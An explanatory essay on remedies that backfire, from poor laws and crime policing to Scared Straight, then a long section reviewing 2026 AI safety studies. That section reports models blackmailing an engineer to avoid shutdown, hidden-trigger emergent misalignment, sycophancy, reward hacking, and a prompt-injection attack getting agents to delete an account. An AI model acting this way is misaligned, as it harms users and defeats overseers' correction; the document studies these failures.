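*Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture that became part of the book, traces the perversity thesis through debates about poverty. In 1833 the English writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the Poor Laws, which provided relief to the poor, "the arch-creator of distress". Britain acted on this argument the next year, and the result shows that a mistaken fear of backfiring can also do a lot of harm. A new law confined relief to workhouses, which officials made so harsh that nobody would choose them over a job. The public reaction was so strong that, in Hirschman's view, it discredited the perversity thesis for decades. In 1984 the American writer Charles Murray made much the same argument about the US welfare state.

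People have since revived the argument in new words. *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) searched the online archives of the US Congress for the phrase "unintended consequences". It appeared fewer than 100 times per two-year Congress until the 1990s, but more than 1,000 times in each of the two Congresses between 2007 and 2010. Part of the rise is a change of vocabulary, since politicians had made the same objection in other words, and both parties use the phrase. Laws surely didn't become ten times as likely to backfire, so the number of such claims is a poor guide to the number of reversals.

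### Hirschman's reasons and his critics

Hirschman gave several reasons for thinking that reversals are rare. One was that claiming a remedy makes things worse flatters the critic, who appears to see what naive reformers have missed. This explains why people might believe in reversals too easily, but it doesn't show that reversals are rare.

His other reasons concern the world itself. Some policies have few unintended consequences, and some unintended consequences are welcome. People may work less if they can live on unemployment benefit, but they are unlikely to blind themselves to qualify for a disability pension. Where people do react, Hirschman expected the reaction to cancel only part of the benefit. He gave seat belts as an example, and Cohen and Einav's study of seat-belt laws later supported him. Governments also make policy in small, repeated steps, so officials have a good chance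 of noticing and correcting a policy that backfires.

That last argument is the most important, but it depends on the harm appearing quickly and people being able to trace it to its cause. Governments count road deaths every year, but fuel in a forest and houses behind a levee build up over decades, and the officials who made the decisions have usually left before the disaster. If Hirschman is right about correction, new remedies should also backfire more often than established ones, because people will already have abandoned some of the older remedies that backfired.

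Hirschman closely investigated one supposed reversal, Colombia's 1936 land reform. The law was meant to turn tenants into owners, but most local accounts said that it had led landowners to evict them instead. After going through the historical record, he concluded that the law had achieved several useful things and that its critics had defamed it. One case can't show how often such accounts are wrong, but it is a good reason to check them.

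The philosopher David Gordon, in The Mises Review's *Tea for One* (1996), replied to Hirschman that an argument isn't wrong just because people keep using it, which Hirschman had already conceded. Gordon added that anyone who accepts a reform's aims can hardly oppose it except by saying that it won't achieve them, so it isn't surprising that opponents keep making this argument.

Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, argued that Hirschman misread his first example, Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution. Burke's main claim was that rebuilding the whole state would destroy rights people already had, which is closer to jeopardy than perversity. Dunn noted that Burke happened to be right in the short term. He also observed that a bias for hope is no better a guide to the truth than a bias for despair. Hirschman came to accept something like this, and added a chapter on the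 clichés of progressives.

Neither side counted how often remedies make things worse. Sunstein proposes testing each claim, and he applies this approach to nudges, measures such as reminders and default settings that steer people without forcing them. He thinks nudges rarely make a problem worse, though he gives no figure either. One exception he cites comes from a study of electronic road signs in Texas that displayed the number of recent traffic deaths. Crashes increased on the roads just past the signs, perhaps because the messages distracted drivers.

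Automatic enrolment in pensions may be another exception. Many American employers automatically enrol staff in a savings plan at a default rate of 3% of pay. Suppose 100 employees earn $50,000 each. Without automatic enrolment, 60 join and save 7%, or $210,000 a year in total. With it, 90 join, but many stay at the default and the average rate drops to 4.5%, so total savings fall to $202,500. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that automatic enrolment has often reduced total savings in this way. If so, a higher default would be an easy fix. In this example, an average rate of 5% would bring total savings to $225,000.

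### McCarthy and Rosa on Tenner

The computer scientist John McCarthy reviewed Tenner's book in *Silent revenge of the gypsy moth* (Times Higher Education, 1996). He praised Tenner as judicious but regretted that he had made so few numerical comparisons. McCarthy offered one himself, citing the US road safety agency's figures that airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 22 infants.

Those deaths offset about 1.5% of the lives that airbags saved. Among infants, though, airbags probably killed more than they saved. A baby in a rear-facing seat in the front of a car is very close to the airbag when it inflates, and gets little or no protection from it. An average over all passengers hides this harm. Parents can avoid the danger by putting the baby in the back.

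Manufacturers were redesigning airbags to prevent such deaths. McCarthy guessed that any harm from the redesign would be as small compared with the 22 deaths as the 22 were compared with the 1,500, or about a third of a death. He had no data for this, but the guess is a useful contrast to the idea that every fix creates a problem as large as the last one.

He also asked around at Stanford and IBM to check Tenner's claim that people print their email. Secretaries, administrators and executives often did, but engineers and scientists almost never did.

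Eugene Rosa, the sociologist who accused Tenner of neglecting welcome consequences, argued in his letter to Invention & Technology that people are equally bad at predicting good and bad surprises, so a theory of unintended consequences has to explain both. Tenner had called the good ones "reverse revenge" effects, a name that suggests they are a variety of the bad ones.

Tenner replied that he had needed to keep the book to a manageable length, and that James Burke's popular television series *Connections* already covered happy accidents. He offered some examples for a sequel. Manufacturers of gold-tipped cigarettes in 1920s Germany had to bind gold particles to paper, and their work led to magnetic recording tape. Nuclear weapons engineering contributed to airbags. But he thought these were a different kind of effect, because they show people responding creatively to the unexpected, whereas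 revenge effects show how poorly people predict how complicated systems behave. According to an undated note on NEH's *Edward Tenner* page, he was finishing a book on positive unintended consequences.

Tenner's distinction is reasonable for studying why people fail to foresee things, but it doesn't help determine whether remedies do more good than harm, since an unplanned benefit is still a benefit.

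A list of striking cases can't show how often remedies make things worse because it doesn't include the total number of remedies tried. Fifty backfires could be half of 100 remedies or half a per cent of 10,000. McCarthy's example was the gypsy moth, which a 19th-century enthusiast brought to the United States in the hope of founding a silk industry. The industry never appeared, and the moth has been damaging American forests ever since. A list of disasters would include the moth but leave out useful introductions such as horses, cattle and potatoes. To find out how often introduced species cause harm, you would need a record of all of them or a random sample.

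### Does crime just move round the corner?

Criminologists have come closer than most to keeping such a record. Tenner suspected that burglar alarms had promoted crime in other places, and many people assume that preventing crime in one street moves it to the next, an effect researchers call displacement. Researchers have also found the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in nearby streets that received no extra protection. Burglars may not know exactly where the extra patrols end, or may not think a new target is worth the trouble of finding. When researchers interviewed burglars in the 1980s, fewer than half said they would look for another target if something stopped them.

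Suppose extra patrols prevent 100 burglaries in one neighbourhood. If 30 more occur next door, the offset is 30%. If 10 fewer occur next door, the patrols have prevented 110 in total and the offset is −10%. The patrols have backfired only if burglaries next door rise by more than 100.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed measures that make crime harder or riskier, such as better locks, cameras and street closures. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 contained some information on what happened to other crime. Many of these covered several areas or types of crime, which gave 574 checks. Displacement, in which crime shifts to another place or form, appeared in 26% of the checks, and diffusion, in which the benefits spread to other crime, in 27%.

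So unexpected benefits were about as common as unexpected harms, as Rosa might have expected. The 26% also includes cases where only a little crime moved, so it is not a rate of reversals. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare displaced crime with prevented crime, and in those, less crime was displaced than prevented on average.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whose website hosts the evaluations, advises treating these percentages as a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the studies were too weak to confirm either, and a few gave no data. Most studies also looked only at neighbouring areas. About one check in twenty looked for crime at other times of day, so the studies would usually have missed a burglar who switched from evenings to mornings.

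Earlier reviews of fewer studies had reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, report that John Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies in 1993, and that René Hesseling found none in 22 of 55 a year later. Bowers and colleagues pooled 16 studies of policing that concentrated on particular places. Crime fell significantly where the police were active. It did not change significantly in the surrounding areas, although the trend there was downwards.

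The most recent of these reviews covers "hot spots" policing, which sends officers to the few streets or buildings where crime is most concentrated. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, searched for every published or unpublished study up to February 2017 that had a comparison group. They found 65 studies containing 78 tests, and 62 of the tests reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The other 16 include tests that found no effect, so not all of them were reversals. Nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. The average reduction was small, and smaller still in the randomised trials, which suggests that weaker studies overstated the effect.

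One very large trial suggests otherwise. In 2016 Bogotá let researchers randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as street lighting, both, or neither (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019, *Place-based interventions at scale*). The measures had modest, uncertain effects on the treated streets, and crime, especially property crime, moved nearby. According to the paper's summary, the researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 or 3%. Homicides and rapes seemed to fall by about 5%, possibly because people commit them on impulse and don't go looking for another street.

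Counting tests gives the Bogotá trial the same weight as a study of a few street corners. The trial is one of the best tests of displacement because the researchers followed effects across a whole city, and it suggests that the offset from displaced property crime can be large. It doesn't show that policing increased crime overall, and the programme may still have been worthwhile if the fall in homicides is real.

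### Scared Straight

Some crime-prevention programmes have clearly made things worse. In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began shouting at visiting teenagers about the horrors of prison, to frighten them out of crime. A 1978 documentary, *Scared Straight!*, made the programme famous. It reported that 16 of the 17 teenagers it filmed stayed out of trouble for three months, but it did not show how many would have done so anyway.

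The criminologist James Finckenauer compared teenagers who had visited Rahway with others who had not. Within six months, 19 of the 46 visitors (41%) and four of the 35 others (11%) had committed a new offence. Staff had not always followed the random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Anthony Petrosino and colleagues later collected every trial of such prison visits that had assigned young people at random or nearly so. They found nine American trials with almost 1,000 participants, and seven had usable figures on new offences. Across those seven trials, the visits raised the odds of offending by about 70%. If 40% of a group would have offended without a visit, about 53% would offend after one.

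This is a reversal by any definition, because the programme's only purpose was to reduce crime. It also counts against Hirschman's argument about correction. In one of the nine trials, held in Michigan in 1967, a decade before the documentary, 43% of the boys who visited a prison offended again, compared with 17% of those who did not visit. Few people noticed, and prison visits continued for decades even after the later trials. A new television series about them began in 2011. People running these programmes saw frightened teenagers promise to reform, and they could not have detected the harm without a comparison group.

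Researchers chose to review prison visits partly because they doubted that the visits worked, so the average effect found in Petrosino's review can't show how often other programmes backfire.

### Counting harmful results

In 2014, Brandon Welsh and Michael Rocque tried to estimate a broader rate by examining 645 results from 15 systematic reviews of crime prevention, which covered measures ranging from street lighting to the treatment of offenders. Only 22 of the results, or 3.4%, showed a statistically significant harmful effect.

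Some of those 22 may be due to chance. By the usual standard, a programme that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly harmful. If all 645 results had come from programmes that had no effect, about 16 would have looked harmful. Most of the programmes did some good, so chance should have produced fewer than that. However, small studies often miss real harm, and places that evaluate a programme may run it more carefully than other places do. A few per cent is therefore a plausible rate for evaluated crime programmes, but the true figure could easily be twice as high.

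Medicine has more trials, but the published rates don't show how often treatments worsen the problem they were meant to treat. In 2022 Jeremy Howick and colleagues examined 1,567 treatments from a random sample of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They found statistically significant evidence of harm for 127, which is 8% of all the treatments and 22% of the 577 for which the reviews had measured harms. Most of these harms were side effects. A drug that cures an infection but causes nausea would count as harmful.

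Vinay Prasad and colleagues reported a much higher figure in 2013. They read ten years of a leading medical journal and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than an older or simpler one, or was worse. Prasad called these "reversals", meaning reversals of medical opinion. Many of the practices had simply added no benefit. Researchers tend to test established practices that they already doubt, so the rate for all of medicine is probably lower.

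These samples include only remedies that somebody evaluated. To measure how often Tenner's thesis holds, researchers would have to follow a random sample of new technologies for decades, which nobody has done. Estimates also vary within a single field. In energy efficiency, offsets above 100% are rare in studies of households but common in models of whole economies.

### What a rate can settle

Even a rough rate is useful because of how it combines with the size of the gains and losses. Suppose a remedy reverses with probability *p*. It produces a gain *G* if it works and a loss *L* if it reverses, both compared with doing nothing. The expected result is

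(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

This is positive, and the remedy is worth having, when

*L*/*G* < (1 − *p*)/*p*

| Chance of reversal (*p*) | Remedy is worth having if the loss is less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the gain |
| 3% | 32 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 20% | 4 times the gain |
| 50% | The gain |

Someone who thinks that one remedy in five backfires should still accept a typical one, unless a reversal does at least four times as much harm as a success does good. To reject remedies in general, a pessimist has to show that reversals are very common or that they do much more harm than successes do good.

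The limits are stricter if some remedies do nothing. If 60% work, 35% have no effect and 5% make things worse, the limit on the loss falls from 19 times the gain to 12 times (60 ÷ 5). The gain should be measured after subtracting any partial offset and the cost of the remedy.

In 2004 the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, a research agency of the state legislature, estimated that programmes like Scared Straight cost society about $11,000 per participant, almost all of it from additional crime. Suppose a new youth programme would gain society $2,000 per participant if it worked and lose $11,000 if it backfired. It would be worth trying only if its chance of backfiring was below about 15%. By Welsh and Rocque's figures, most crime programmes would meet that condition.

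Testing can make a risky remedy worth trying. Suppose a remedy would save 10 lives a year for 20 years if it works, but has a 20% chance of reversing and causing 100 deaths a year instead. Over the full 20 years, the expected result is a net loss of 240 lives. If officials run a proper comparison and stop after one year when the remedy is doing harm, the chance of a reversal is still 20%, but it would cause at most 100 deaths, against a possible gain of 200 lives. The expected result is then a net gain of 140 lives. This is an example of Hirschman's correction, and it works only if the harm shows up within a year and people can undo it.

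Past rates are much less useful when a reversal would be a catastrophe. If none of 100 comparable remedies had reversed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. That would be reassuring if the possible loss was ten times the gain, but not if it was 1,000 times the gain. The chance of a reversal would then have to be below 0.1%, and establishing that would take about 3,000 comparable remedies with no reversals. Engineers don't have 3,000 earlier versions of a reactor's safety device to count, so they can only work out how the new one could fail, including whether a piece could come loose and block the coolant.

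## AI training safeguards that worsen the behaviour they target

AI researchers can copy a language model, give one copy a safeguard and put the same questions to both, as several studies from 2026 did. This often makes the effect of a safeguard clearer in AI training than it is for alarms, forests, roads or levees, since nobody can observe the same river valley both with and without a levee. However, most of the studies used small models or artificial tests, which limits how much they reveal about the systems people use.

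### How a language model learns to behave

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, through the model and adjust its parameters to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a villain's speech, but developers have not yet trained it to be helpful or honest.

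Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers usually start by fine-tuning it to produce replies like those in example conversations. They may then show it pairs of replies and adjust it to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or another program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

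Safety training uses the same methods with particular material, such as conversations in which the assistant refuses to help with a crime. Developers can also change what the model does, without changing its parameters, by putting written instructions at the start of every conversation.

### Reversals and partial fixes

A safeguard on a language model has reversed if the model shows more of the targeted misbehaviour than it would without the safeguard. Many other safeguards work in some situations and fail in others. The table shows the difference with invented figures for a model that sometimes gives dangerous answers, where one request in ten is about computer code.

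| | Dangerous answers to ordinary requests | Dangerous answers to coding requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| Safeguard that does nothing for code | 0% | 40% | 4% |
| Safeguard that backfires on code | 0% | 60% | 6% |
| Safeguard that backfires overall | 25% | 40% | 26.5% |

The second row shows a partial fix. In the third, the safeguard makes the behaviour worse for programmers, although users as a whole are much safer than before. A developer who tests only ordinary requests would see complete success in both cases.

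### Stories and warnings about dangerous AI

The web contains many stories about murderous machines and many essays by safety researchers about how AI might deceive people. If models learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, the warnings could help cause the behaviour they describe.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most text about AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus machine-written documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

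Each model then answered 4,174 questions that offered two possible actions, such as building a successor that shares its developers' goals or building one that is secretly loyal to the AI itself. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
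|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues found that extra text about misaligned AI raised misaligned choices by six points in the situations the text described, but not in others. Chance could account for some of this difference, because they did only one training run for each kind of text. After identical post-training, the model that had read the extra misaligned text made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The increase in misaligned choices persisted after post-training in some versions where they added the misaligned documents only late in pretraining.

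The filtered model is better evidence that existing text about AI does some damage. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI and fiction about evil machines, so this result can't show whether safety researchers' warnings are to blame. Withholding such warnings would be a poor remedy in any case, since adding text about aligned AI worked much better than removing text.

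That improvement is far too large to be chance, and it extended to situations the documents didn't cover. It also lasted through post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the aligned text then made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the text lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding it only in the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so developers could try it on a model they already have.

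Post-training did slightly increase misaligned choices in the model trained on text about aligned AI, which looks like a small reversal. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety conversations being mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception and seeking power. However, only 150,000 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations concerned safety, so the others may have caused the increase.

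Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. These models were too weak for the researchers to test on long tasks with real tools, where a model that picks the right written answer might still do the wrong thing.

### Clean test results and hidden triggers

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines three remedies, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The first mixes harmless conversations into the bad training data. The second adds harmless training afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, states in the bad examples that the behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit.

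Mixing seemed to work almost perfectly on standard questions. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 2% at most. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write their answers as Python code.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o with the coding instruction | GPT-4.1 with the coding instruction |
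|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The trigger can also be a non-technical topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, one-fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

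The other two remedies left similar gaps. Some models still misbehaved in response to coding cues after training on 10,000 harmless conversations. After inoculation prompting, instructions that resembled the original statement could trigger misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite.

These remedies are partial fixes. Dubiński and colleagues say they often lower misbehaviour even when the trigger is present, so a treated model is usually better than an untreated one. But when the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, with the coding instruction in place, it gave more misaligned answers after training on some intermediate mixtures of insecure code and harmless data than on mixtures with more insecure code.

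GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are commercial models, so model size is less of an objection here. The training data is artificial, because no developer would knowingly use so many bad examples. But models still showed hidden misalignment when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data, and bad examples that slip into real training data would also be mixed with many harmless ones.

### Safety training under pressure to please

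Reinforcement learning can undo some of the effects of earlier safety training if it rewards the wrong behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 assistant models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half of the users wanted approval for a bad idea. One of them, an aspiring fashion model, asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the assistant replied, "you'd be a fool not to try". A safe reply could also have scored well by being friendly and asking questions.

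When the assistant played a therapist, larger models exploited these users less than smaller ones did. The correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Larger models exploited them more when the assistant was a general adviser (+0.81) or the subject was politics (+0.72).

The effect of model size changed direction between settings, which does not by itself show that safety training helps in one setting and harms in another. The researchers tested safety training more directly in the therapy setting, where they also trained two models of about 7 billion parameters that had not been through post-training. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest assistant models, while some assistant models close to their size showed little or no exploitation. Post-training therefore seems to have protected users in that setting. There is no such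 comparison to show whether it did so in the other two.

Developers could have trouble predicting this problem, because most of the seven standard safety benchmarks did not predict which models would develop it. Three models from the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, started therapy training with no measured tendency to exploit the vulnerable users. The 4-billion-parameter model still ended up worse than models a fraction of its size.

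The study's main weakness is its simulated users. A language model estimated their satisfaction, and real people might reward different replies. Three human raters did broadly agree with the automatic judge's harmfulness scores, although they rated some of the advice as more harmful.

### Consistency training and flattery

Consistency training teaches a model to give consistent answers, for example when someone rephrases a question. It requires few resources because the model generates its own training examples. But the model can still give the same wrong answer each time.

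Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first gave models a known flaw and then checked whether consistency training made it better or worse. They used seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, four flaws and repeated runs, which produced 108 deliberately flawed models. They then compared seven methods of consistency training. The results depended mostly on the flaw:

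- Reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task to get a high score, usually fell. The two best methods reduced it in 80% of runs.
- Emergent misalignment also usually fell, with the two best methods reducing it in about three-quarters of runs.
- Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, usually rose. Depending on the method, it fell in only 12 to 42% of runs.
- Reliance on misleading shortcuts in the training data showed little systematic change.

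The rise in sycophancy is the clearest reversal in this group of studies. One of the seven methods trains a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has suggested an answer, so that the user's opinion doesn't sway it. This method made sycophancy worse more often than better. Increased sycophancy is harder to classify as a reversal when it comes from methods that developers use to improve answers in general, because those methods weren't specifically meant to reduce it.

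Africa and Mani proved a result that explains how this can happen. Suppose a model flatters the user in half of its replies. A training method has it write three replies, picks the one with the highest score and trains the model on that one. If the score is unrelated to flattery, half of the chosen replies will still flatter. If the score always ranks flattering replies above honest ones, the chosen reply will flatter unless all three are honest, which happens one time in eight, so 87.5% of the chosen replies will flatter. If the score always ranks honest replies higher, the figure falls to 12.5%. Writing more replies makes the effect stronger in either direction.

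Training a model on its own replies, without selecting among them, accounted for much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Africa and Mani argue that training removes flaws that appear only with some wordings of a question and reinforces those that appear however it is worded, which loosely resembles selection for resistance.

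The wide range of models makes this stronger evidence than a single experiment. Still, the percentages measure how often a flaw grew, not by how much. The sycophancy test was also narrow, checking whether a model would confirm a user's wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem. The researchers planted each flaw by fine-tuning, and planted flaws may respond differently from those a model picks up during ordinary training. Developers who use consistency training have good reason to check for sycophancy afterwards, but the study doesn't show that they will find more of it in a commercial model.

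### The same safety instructions in English and Japanese

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) reports a more dramatic reversal, although the safeguards were written instructions rather than training. In the first of four studies, a language model played all ten residents of a fictional facility run by an authority figure. Over 15 rounds, the events became increasingly coercive and sexual. Some residents had instructions to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Fukui ran 150 simulations and scored each on an index of "collective pathology", where higher is worse.

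| Residents with safety instructions | Average index, English | Average index, Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 2 of 10 | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 5 of 10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 8 of 10 | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| All 10 | −1.22 | +1.00 |

The instructions worked in English, but in Japanese the index rose as more residents received them. This is a reversal if the index measures what Fukui intends.

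The weak point is the index, which a program calculated by counting keywords and other markers. Sexual content and private thoughts raised the score, and protective remarks lowered it. A resident who thinks "this is wrong" and then refuses could therefore raise the index, and a refusal that names a sexual act might also count as sexual content. When all ten Japanese-speaking residents had safety instructions, 93 of their 134 private thoughts came in the round that first introduced sexual themes. They also resisted an order to keep silent more often than residents without instructions (74% versus 52%). The Japanese result shows that the instructions changed how the residents talked, but it does not clearly show that the residents treated each other worse.

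Fukui's explanation is that appeals to group harmony, which made up 89% of protective remarks in Japanese and 41% in English, encourage people to go along with the group. That is plausible, but the Japanese share was 89% with or without the instructions. Fukui also likens the result to risk compensation, though the study didn't measure whether the characters took more risks because they felt protected. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Japanese-speaking characters read their instructions in English or in translation. If they read them in English, the mixture of languages could be part of the cause.

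The Japanese effect was also much smaller than the English one and rested on 15 simulations per row of the table. Fukui had not predicted it, and the results supported none of the four hypotheses from a pilot study. A later study of three model families found the benefit in English in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. Another study of 16 languages found the intended benefit in eight. The evidence justifies testing safety instructions in every language a company serves, but it is too weak to establish that they generally backfire in Japanese.

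### Can more safety training make a model less safe?

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that additional safety training, which developers assume is useless at worst, can make a model less safe. They focus on agents, which are models that use tools for tasks such as sending messages or moving money. Whether deleting an account is harmful depends on what the user authorised, and the text given to the model may not show this. Li and Zhao therefore think that a model trained to refuse dangerous-looking text will learn to react to certain words instead of recognising unauthorised acts.

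*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) compared standard models with versions that had extra training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the defences included StruQ and SecAlign. In one example, the models were asked to delete a user's account as part of "QA testing". A standard model refused, but a version with the extra training carried out the request.

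| Model | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, standard | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral, standard | 12.8% | 0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% |

Three of the four defended models refused fewer of the 289 attacks than the standard version did, but the way the researchers chose the attacks made this result more likely. They chose 160 because a standard model refused them and a defended one did not, and the other 129 because they often got past the defences.

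Suppose a standard model refuses 800 of 1,000 attacks and a defended model refuses 900. The defence is an improvement, but there may still be 50 attacks that only the standard model refuses. On a test of just those 50, the standard model would score 100% and the defended model zero. Li and Zhao acknowledge that they designed the collection to show what kinds of failure occur, not to estimate how well a defence works overall.

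They also ran a broader test of a third defence, Meta SecAlign, with 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts. The standard model refused 79.6% of the attacks, while the defended model refused 68.0%. However, this defence relies on developers to label outside material as untrusted, and the attacks in that test had no such label. When the researchers added it, the defended model refused 79.6%, which was no better than the standard model.

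Li and Zhao reply that developers can't label attacks without already knowing which texts are attacks. But developers only need to know where a text came from to label it. In another of their experiments, Li and Zhao labelled everything that the agent's tools returned.

The damage to ordinary work is better established. On 97 agent tasks, SecAlign cut Mistral's completion rate from 50.5% to 1.0%, and the Llama version often responded that it couldn't use tools it had. Such severe damage isn't inevitable, since Meta SecAlign reduced completion by only one percentage point.

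One good example is enough to show that safety training can have negative value, and consistency training is a better example than the account deletion. Li and Zhao go further and argue for removing such defences from models and controlling what agents are permitted to do instead. Tests on selected attacks and small models can't support that recommendation. The "standard" models had also been through ordinary post-training, so earlier safety training may be why they were willing to refuse the deletion.

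### Teaching a model the reasons

Some of the strongest evidence that safety training works comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers sometimes acted very unethically in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced this behaviour.

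Researchers concluded that earlier safety training had left a gap rather than backfired. Nearly all of that training was chat, so when Claude had tools and faced a dilemma, it acted as pretraining text suggests an AI would. In one test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that models learn expectations about AI from their training text.

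Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and showed the assistant doing the right thing. This lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then used similar scenarios but had the assistant explain its values and reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this material, the rate fell to about 1%.

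A set of 3 million tokens of conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In these conversations, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice. The results depended on the quality of that advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When they skipped that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no treatment.

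Text that contained no conversations also helped. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI characters behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted when the researchers continued training a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning.

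Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to those used to test it, and its blackmail rate in the tests was close to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios that resemble a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

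Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced this kind of misbehaviour by training models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Kutasov was one of the advisers, so this support is not fully independent.

These experiments are closer to real use than most of the studies that found harm, because they involved commercial models and Anthropic has applied the methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5. But Anthropic was testing its own products and changed many things at once, so a good score for a released model doesn't show which change was responsible. Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on the blackmail tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods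 to stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

### AI agents that look for safeguards

If researchers can test hundreds of safeguards, they don't need to guess which will work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to do this testing. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tested them and built on the best results.

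The researchers measured each method by how much it closed the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score. If a model is honest in 50% of cases before treatment and 91% afterwards, the method has closed 82% of the gap. The table gives the best result for each failure.

| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following injected instructions | 79% |
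| Giving in to jailbreaks (tricks to get harmful answers) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making unsupported claims | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

The tests for each failure differ, so the ranking is only rough, but sycophancy again seems hard to remove.

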